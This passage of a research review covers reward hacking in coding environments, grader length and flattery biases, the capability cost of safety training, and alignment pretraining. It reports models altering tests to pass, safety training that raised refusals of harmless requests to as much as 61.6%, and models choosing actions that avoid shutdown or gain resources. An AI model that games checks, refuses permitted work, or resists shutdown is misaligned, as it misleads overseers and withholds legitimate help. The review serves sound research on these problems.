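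Two further experiments support the idea that the models returned to hacking because they rarely earned reward honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, though Llama still did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could influence each update, both models returned to hacking sooner, and the lower the limit, the sooner they did.

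They also tested corrections, both in this environment and in a clean one where the models could not alter the tests during training. In the table, "solved" is the share of problems the models solved on a final test they could not alter, and the hack rate comes from a separate test they could alter.

| Training environment and correction | Phi-4-mini: hacked (%) | Phi-4-mini: solved (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked (%) | Llama-3.2-3B: solved (%) |
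|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackable, none | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Hackable, activation steering | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Hackable, penalty from an AI judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Hackable, penalty from internal activations | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Clean, none | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| Clean, penalty from internal activations | 2.7 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 |

In the hackable environment, the best correction, a penalty, raised Phi-4-mini's real success rate from 1.2% to 12.0%, but it changed almost nothing in the clean environment. Keeping the tests out of the model's reach worked better than any correction. The penalty recovered only about three quarters of the performance Phi-4-mini lost to the loophole and two thirds of what Llama lost. The loophole also hurt performance on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, where Phi-4-mini solved 57.3% after hackable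 training, 65.2% with the correction and 68.2% after clean training.

The correction uses 60 pairs of sentences about situations other than coding. In each pair, one sentence describes exploiting a measure and the other doing the job properly. The average difference between the model's activations for the two gives a "shortcut" direction, and each answer gets a score for how far its activations point that way. If an answer's score is z standard deviations above the average for its group, the method multiplies the reward by

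1 − α / (1 + e^(−z))

Answers at or below the average keep their full reward. At the setting Wu and Tang chose, α = 2, the factor is negative for every answer above the average, although they describe it as a discount. A successful hack worth 3.5 points with z = 1 then earns −1.6. With α = 1 it earns 0.9, more than the 0.5 for a program that compiles but fails the tests. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. The formula also penalises honest answers that score above average, but the results in the clean environment suggest that this did little harm.

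*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports an extreme case. In one version of its sorting task, the hack worked on only some prompts, but the difference was too subtle for the model to learn. The model tried the hack on every prompt and never learned the intended behaviour. The paper's method, which leaves the reward unchanged, could not fix this. Penalties for detectable hacks helped slightly, and the researchers expect that removing all reward for hacking would solve the problem, if the developer could detect enough of the hacking.

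Blocking hacks after training has a different effect, because it changes what a model can do without changing what it has learned. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested trained agents with and without stricter limits on access to files and the evaluation. The limits cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. The agents rarely hacked even without the stricter limits, so blocking hacks could remove few of their successes.

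Training with open loopholes does not always reduce ability either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that all contained loopholes. They did the same with versions of the model that they had first taught to follow written rules, including a rule against gaming evaluations. They measured hacking on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. On the tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the hack rate of gpt-oss-20b rose from 3% to 38%. The versions taught the rules also learned to hack.

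On the original tasks with correct tests, the same training raised the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved and lowered the share of SWE-bench problems solved. The training may have taught the models something useful about writing and running code, even though it also rewarded cheating. The rise on LiveCodeBench doesn't show that the loopholes were harmless, because the models might have improved more without them. We can't tell without solve rates from similar training in secure environments.

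### Length and style as shortcuts in the grader

Developers cannot score an essay or a piece of advice with tests, so they use a reward model or an AI judge. These graders have spurious heuristics of their own. Besides the preferences for agreement and position described earlier, many give long answers higher scores, so the model can easily raise its score by writing more.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and the judge tended to favor longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the regression's prediction for answers of equal length. Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and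 its longer answers add 0.6 to the log-odds. Removing the length term gives log-odds of −0.19, or a win rate of 45%.

This correction changes only the score, not the model. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more, so the correction could also remove useful information. *RainbowPO* (2024) reports that the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This suggests that it removed more error than useful information.

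Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied graders' preferences for length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to exaggerate one of these features in a reply while keeping the rest as similar as possible, then compared the graders' choices with people's. The graders disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and reward models disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For lists, reward models disagreed on only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. Removing the preference for lists entirely would therefore make a reward model agree less with people.

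The preferences in the training data were fairly weak. When only one of two replies used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version was labeled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, did not fall. Based on the break-even example, we would expect a small loss in performance at most, since such weak cues decide few comparisons on ordinary data. But the correction was also modest, and the models still disagreed with people on about a third of the test pairs.

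Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, corrected reward models without retraining them. The final step of these models multiplies the internal representation of a reply by a vector of weights, w. The method finds a direction C in the representation that varies with a feature such as length, and subtracts part of w along it:

new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

If λ is 1, the new weights ignore that direction completely. For each feature, the researchers chose the strength that changed the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs below a small limit set in advance.

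On three benchmarks that test for such biases, the correction raised average accuracy over five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8%, from 32.8% to 50.8%, and from 67.0% to 73.9%. The second benchmark consists of pairs in which style conflicts with the human choice, so a model that follows style scores below 50%. Even after the correction, the average there was only about chance. These results do not measure the corrected models' accuracy on ordinary pairs.

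A more informative test is to train a language model on the corrected reward and see what it learns. The researchers trained two small models with the original and edited versions of one reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the replies.

| Model and reward | Quality (1–10) | Needless length | Flattery and agreement | Words per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
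| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the original reward, Qwen3-4B learned to write 57 more words per reply with almost no gain in quality. With the edited reward, quality improved by 0.29 points and length hardly changed. The correction may have helped because it removed an easier way to raise the reward, as closing a loophole does in a coding task. For Llama-3.2-3B, the edited reward made replies shorter and less flattering but neither raised nor lowered their quality. Quality was rated by an AI judge, which may have similar preferences.

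### When a length penalty makes answers worse

Penalising length directly can be harmful. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a reply. The penalty shortened replies as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. The model's MMLU score did not change.

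A likely reason is that caveats and reasoning make answers longer. Suppose the reward model gives 10 points to a careful answer of 60 tokens and 8 to a blunt one of 20. A penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens lowers the careful answer to 5.2 and the blunt one to 6.4, so training now favours the blunt one. MMLU may have been unaffected because choosing a letter leaves little room for caveats or reasoning.

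Like the image classifiers that switched from one cue to another, the model can shift to a feature the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of replies can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that merely shifts the bias or lowers real quality. Training on the corrected reward leads the model to write replies unlike those in the set, and the damage may appear only in those new replies. They recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two models or to select among their replies, then measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. Liu and colleagues later came closer by using two models and measuring length and flattery, but they relied on an overall quality rating instead of checking facts.

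Another approach is to give the grader better evidence. For web pages, the Qwen team compared judges that look at screenshots, and in some cases also read the code, with one that operates the page in a browser by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms. *The Verification Horizon* reports that models trained with the screenshot judges wrote longer and longer code to raise their scores. With the interactive judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The team also used the interactive judge to choose the best of four attempts as training examples for a larger model, whose score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The baseline was the same model before this extra training, so some of the gain may come from the additional examples rather than the choice of judge.

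## Capability costs and gains of safety training as a whole

Each correction described so far targeted one habit, so experimenters could often tell why scores rose or fell. Safety training in practice changes many behaviours at once, including how readily a model refuses, how long it thinks and how closely it follows instructions. A general benchmark score combines the effects of all these changes, many of which are unrelated to any spurious heuristic.

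### The first taxes and bonuses

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured how a very mild intervention affected capability. Without changing the weights, they put a prompt of about 4,600 words before each task, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of Python problems, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. On Lambada, a text-completion test, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt, but changes in formatting affected scores far more.

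The prompt did not target any heuristic, and the researchers also changed the format by presenting each problem as a request from a human to an assistant. The large models may have improved simply because this format made the task clearer, and the small ones may have done worse because, as Askell and colleagues suggest, the long prompt confused them.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found a cost from training. They turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT by fine-tuning it on human demonstrations and then applying RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. But RLHF lowered scores on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. The remedy was to keep training on ordinary text at the same time, so that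 the model maximised

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text)

The added text reduced the performance losses on every dataset and put the model ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising β, which holds the model closer to its starting point, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

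Adding ordinary text to the training recovered many of the lost points without making raters like the answers less. Ordinary text does not teach a model which answers raters prefer, so this is good evidence that much of the loss came from forgetting rather than from learning the behaviour raters wanted. The tests also covered a small part of how customers used the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

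The effect of training, like that of prompting, depended on model size. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) applied RLHF to models with up to 52 billion parameters and tested them on seven benchmarks. Small models lost a lot of accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained only the question, and kept the same accuracy when it also contained solved examples.

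RLHF probably raised the large models' scores by making them better at recognising what a question asked for, without giving them new knowledge. Solved examples also show a model what kind of answer to give, and once the large models had them, RLHF added nothing. The coding results support this explanation. RLHF raised the scores of large models that had already trained on Python, although the human feedback contained almost no code. A suitable prompt raised the 52-billion-parameter model's score slightly more than RLHF did.

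Small models may have lost capability partly for reasons other than their size. Bai and colleagues collected the feedback from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and they note that this may have made the data better suited to large models. They also listed the answer options explicitly in multiple-choice questions, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

### The safety tax on reasoning models

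Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, have renewed discussion of the capability lost through safety training. They are often less safe than ordinary chat models. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched the thinking mode of four Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. All four gave a higher share of unsafe final answers with thinking on, and in the 1.7-billion-parameter model the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. Developers therefore have a reason to add safety training after reasoning training.

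Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured how much capability a reasoning model loses in safety training. They started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model based on a Qwen chat model, and fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe replies. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every reply was the same short thought followed by a refusal. The other, a sample of SafeChain, contained long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. The table gives accuracy on competition maths (AIME 2024), graduate science (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH-500), and the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that received a harmful answer.

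| Percent | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by almost 31 points and left the model 8 points below the chat model it came from, so it did more than undo the reasoning training. A large loss was likely because every training example ended in a refusal or another safe reply to a harmful question, and in DirectRefusal every thought was short. A model can fit such data by learning a new shortcut, which is to think briefly and decline whatever it reads. We cannot tell from the accuracy scores whether the model learned this shortcut or forgot mathematics.

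Huang and colleagues conclude that a trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. One of their results fits this poorly, because the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of LIMO-32B, another model based on the same Qwen model, from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. In a third model, from DeepSeek, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, so the researchers suspect that training data close to a model's own style do less damage.

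### Safety data in the model's own words

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by having the model rewrite the safety training data before being trained on it. The model rephrased each chain of thought and each answer separately. When a rewrite was too long or commented on the instructions, the researchers used the original text instead. They then trained s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model, on either the original or the rewritten data. Before safety training, it averaged 57.8% accuracy on four reasoning tests, and 38.3% of its replies to harmful requests were safe.

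| Safety dataset | Reasoning accuracy (%), original data | Reasoning accuracy (%), rewritten data | Safe replies (%), original data | Safe replies (%), rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting recovered up to 30 points of reasoning accuracy and reduced safety by at most about 3 points. The model still ended 9 to 16 points below its starting accuracy, so either unfamiliar style explains only part of the loss or the rewriting removed only part of the unfamiliarity.

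The gains were large for the two datasets whose chains of thought follow a fixed pattern. DirectRefusal repeats one short thought, and R1-ACT puts every thought into the same three steps. STAR-1, whose reasoning is freer, gained only 3.4 points. Rewriting probably broke up the fixed patterns, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather than a match with the model's own style. Kim and Kim's stock refusal sentences did similar damage in a different setting.

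Some of the scores also cannot be measures of knowledge. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing gives about 10%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Some responses may have reached the tests' limit of 5,000 tokens for thinking and answer together.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, go further and have the model write all the safety data itself. They give a mathematical reason. Let α be the probability that the model's own reply to a prompt passes a safety filter, and measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For any set of replies that all pass the filter,

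distance from the original model = −log α + distance from the model's own passing replies

The second term is zero only if the training replies have the same distribution as the model's own replies after failures are removed. Replies from an outside teacher therefore add some distance unless the teacher writes just like the model. Removing failures changes little on harmless questions. If 98% of a model's replies to maths problems pass the filter, removing the other 2% can change the accuracy of the training replies by at most 2 points.

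The theorem describes the training data, so a model that learns from the data imperfectly can still lose ability. A model that complies with most harmful requests also produces few safe replies to learn from. Lee and colleagues therefore tell the model that the request is harmful and it should refuse, keep the replies that pass as safe, and remove the instruction before training. The instruction makes these replies somewhat different from those the model would give without it.

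In Qwen3-1.7B, the method reduced harmful replies on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 52.7% to 28.7%, while average accuracy on four reasoning tests fell only from 64.9% to 64.4%. But DirectRefusal also reduced accuracy only slightly in these experiments. It lowered the average by 4.3 points in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.9 points in the 1.7-billion one and 0.2 points in the 4-billion one, compared with 39 points for Xie and colleagues' model.

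The most obvious difference is the training method. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which restricts the update to a few components, while the groups led by Huang and Xie mainly changed all the weights. This suggests that the size of the weight change matters at least as much as the source of the data, but the models and tests also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of LoRA.

### The tax as a difference in reasoning score

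Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the tax a formal definition. If J(θ) is the average score of a model with weights θ on harmless reasoning problems, and θ₀ are its weights before safety training, then

tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

They also propose a way to keep it small. Their method trains a model on safety, maths, code and other problems together, using rewards that a grader can check. For safety, another language model checks, for example, whether the reasoning recognises a harmful request and whether the answer agrees with the reasoning. At each step, one gradient g_s gives the direction that improves safety and another, g_r, the direction that improves reasoning. If their inner product is negative, the safety step would harm reasoning, so the method removes the conflicting part:

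new g_s = g_s − (g_s·g_r / g_r·g_r) × g_r

With g_r = (1, 0) and g_s = (−1, 2), the new safety direction is (0, 2), which still improves safety but no longer moves against reasoning. Sun and colleagues prove that, under a smoothness assumption, only effects proportional to the square of the step size can then add up to a loss in reasoning performance. The guarantee covers the reasoning problems used in training, but not abilities those problems leave out.

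| Percent | Safety average | Maths, code and knowledge average | LiveCodeBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.0 → 82.7 | 45.9 → 47.4 | 13.3 → 13.9 | 41.4 → 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 → 92.8 | 65.5 → 64.8 | 39.8 → 33.7 | 48.6 → 50.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.8 → 94.3 | 73.4 → 73.8 | 50.0 → 51.2 | 67.7 → 64.6 |

The general averages barely moved while safety improved greatly, a far better result than Huang and colleagues'. But the paper's claim to have effectively eliminated the tax is too strong, because the 7B model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench and the 14B model lost 3 on MMLU. The 14B average also rose by 0.5 points only because the model solved one more of AIME's 30 problems, which added 0.7 points to the average.

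Removing conflicting gradients seems to have contributed only part of the benefit. The 7B model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench without this step, and 2.5 and 3.6 points lower without the reasoning problems in the training mix.

A model that practises maths and code during safety training can improve at them, and this improvement can hide a loss of capability caused by the safety training. When Sun and colleagues derive their method, they compare a joint update with an update on reasoning problems alone, a comparison that would reveal such a loss. But their table of results compares the trained model with the original one, which had no extra practice.

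The definition counts every gain as zero, so averaging the tax over several models overstates the overall loss. If three models change by +3, 0 and −3 points, the average change is zero but the average tax is 1 point. The definition also covers only the problems in the test, so it can miss an increase in refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Sun and colleagues' method raised the rate of such refusals from 4.7% to 22.3% on average, even after they added examples to prevent this, and to 47.7% without those examples. DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning accuracy of Lee and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model by less than a point but raised its rate of such refusals from 1.2% to 61.6%.

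Other abilities can improve or get worse. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 models predicted people's choices in games, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base model's predictions were better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In single-round games, the assistant's predictions were better about four times as often as they were worse. The researchers argue that this training shifts predictions toward behaviour people approve of, which helps where people mostly behave that way and hurts where they bluff or retaliate. Whether the training improves or degrades measured performance therefore again depends on the test.

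*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, notes that studies of the capability lost to safety training measure different aspects of the trade-off, and it recommends measuring safety, user preference and task performance together. Those measures would need to include false refusals, because a reasoning benchmark contains few prompts that could trigger them.

### Four sources of loss

At least four different things can lower a model's score after safety training, and they call for different remedies.

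| Source of the loss | Sign that it is at work | What reduces the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The correction removes a useful cue | Accuracy falls where the cue is right and rises where it is wrong | Better learning of the core features |
| Unrelated weight changes cause forgetting | Abilities with no connection to safety decline | Ordinary text or tasks in the training mix, smaller weight changes |
| The training data do not match the model | The loss depends on who wrote the safe replies | Replies that the model writes itself |
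| The developer removes a dangerous ability | The chosen ability declines and others stay the same | Nothing, since the loss is the aim |

Removing a useful cue, the main theme of the earlier sections, can hardly explain the 27-point loss on AIME in Huang and colleagues' experiment. No known cue in a competition maths problem becomes unavailable when a model learns to refuse harmful requests. The result therefore shows that one way of training refusals damages capability, but it is not evidence that a model needs a bad heuristic to do well at maths.

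The effects of forgetting and mismatched data are harder to separate. A model has to change its weights more to imitate unfamiliar text, so mismatched data may do harm mainly by causing forgetting. Xie and colleagues found that reasoning accuracy fell as they added more of the original safety data and rose as they rewrote a larger share of it. Accuracy was lower the further training had shifted the model's outputs. They also found that as few as ten examples could make the model refuse effectively, so much of the weight change from longer training may be unnecessary for safety. An experiment that trained the same model on each kind of data, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, could show how much forgetting and mismatched data each contribute.

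Latif and colleagues limit weight changes directly. Their method tests many slightly altered copies of a model, moves the weights toward the copies that earn the most reward for safe and helpful replies, and pulls them back toward their starting values at every step:

new weights = weights + a × (direction of improvement) − a × λ × (weights − starting weights)

Here a is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. With only 30 training prompts, this made the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B safer and largely preserved its accuracy on 200 maths problems. The study is a single case. The researchers also tested the method without the pull and GRPO with the same reward, but the GRPO comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimisation method.

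A developer may also remove an ability deliberately. Suppose a developer leaves cyberattack material out of the training data to limit misuse, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. Sun and colleagues' formula, applied to that test, gives a tax of 10 points, even though the developer wanted the score to fall.

A model trained without attack material might still be good at hacking, because general programming skill probably carries over to attacks. Because the skills overlap, removing the material could also make the model worse at legitimate security work, such as finding flaws in its user's own code, and a hacking test alone cannot detect that loss. Ouyang and colleagues report that in 2021 Ngo and colleagues removed training documents that a language model linked to a list of trigger phrases. Models trained on the rest wrote less harmful text but were slightly worse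 at modelling language in general. A planned loss of hacking skill isn't evidence about the effect of removing heuristics, because the missing material would have taught a real skill.

### Corrections of social bias

Social bias is closer to a spurious heuristic. A model that reads about a person who jogs after work and a person who uses a wheelchair has no reason to call either one more productive. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, report that Llama-3.1-8B chose the jogger. They compared eight corrections, four based on prompts and four on training, mostly on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, they used only questions whose context does not settle the answer, and computed

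bias-free score = (answers against the stereotype + answers of "cannot tell") / all answers

Overall, prompts worked better than training. Asking Qwen2.5-7B for step-by-step reasoning raised its score from 44.3% to 87.2%, while training it to prefer replies that contradict a stereotype left the score nearly unchanged at 43.4%.

A model can score high on the test even if it has lost much of its ability. A model that answered "cannot tell" to everything would score 100%, because the test leaves out questions whose context gives the answer, where this habit would cause mistakes. A model that always chose the wheelchair user would also score 100%, although it had only reversed the stereotype. Some of the training pairs may encourage such a reversal. In one, the preferred reply describes a physicist getting ready for work as a young woman, and the rejected reply describes the physicist as an older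 white man. The methods for visual question answering that inverted the training frequencies had the same weakness.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, report scores on school science (ARC), school maths (GSM8K) and six fairness tests. They asked ordinary models to review their answers for bias and correct them, then asked the same of a model they had trained to correct biased reasoning. The fairness column averages the six tests.

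| Score before → after self-correction | Fairness | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.7 → 57.1 | 83.8 → 81.9 | 85.1 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 → 66.5 | 88.9 → 85.0 | 84.6 → 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8 → 57.7 | 83.7 → 81.7 | 87.2 → 84.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 → 33.8 | 78.6 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 67.2 |
| Self-Debias, final version | 78.8 → 79.1 | 93.1 → 93.0 | 87.6 → 89.5 |

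The instruction made the ordinary models worse at science and maths and also lowered their average fairness scores, so there was no trade-off between the two. Asking a model to check correct answers for bias probably leads it to abandon some of them, as happens when a user objects without giving a reason.

Self-Debias trains on pairs of biased and corrected reasoning. It keeps the reasoning before the first biased step and teaches the model to prefer the corrected continuation. The final model beat Qwen3-8B, apparently its starting point, by 4 points on fairness, 9.4 on ARC and 0.4 on GSM8K. Most of the ARC gain more likely came from further training in reasoning and answering questions than from removing a heuristic, because school science questions seldom depend on stereotypes. A control model given the same amount of training on material unrelated to bias would show how much of the gain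 came from the extra training.

### Alignment before post-training

Developers can also intervene during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and acted well. The researchers then asked each model, in the role of an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would gain it resources or help it avoid shutdown.

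The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents 9%. On questions about scenarios the documents did not cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Filtering out most text about AI helped less, giving rates of 31% and 22% on the two sets of questions. After identical post-training and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

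The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 points. The baseline is more informative than most because it is a model of the same size trained on nearly the same text, and the added documents did not displace any ordinary text. But four models are too few to tell how much of a difference of a few points is due to chance. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit, so the experiment can be repeated with less compute.

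This can be interpreted as correcting a heuristic. Stories about hostile machines may have taught models to associate the words "AI assistant" with hostile choices. If so, the documents weaken that association by adding counterexamples, much as new sentence pairs did for word overlap. But the documents also teach models directly which option to prefer, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.
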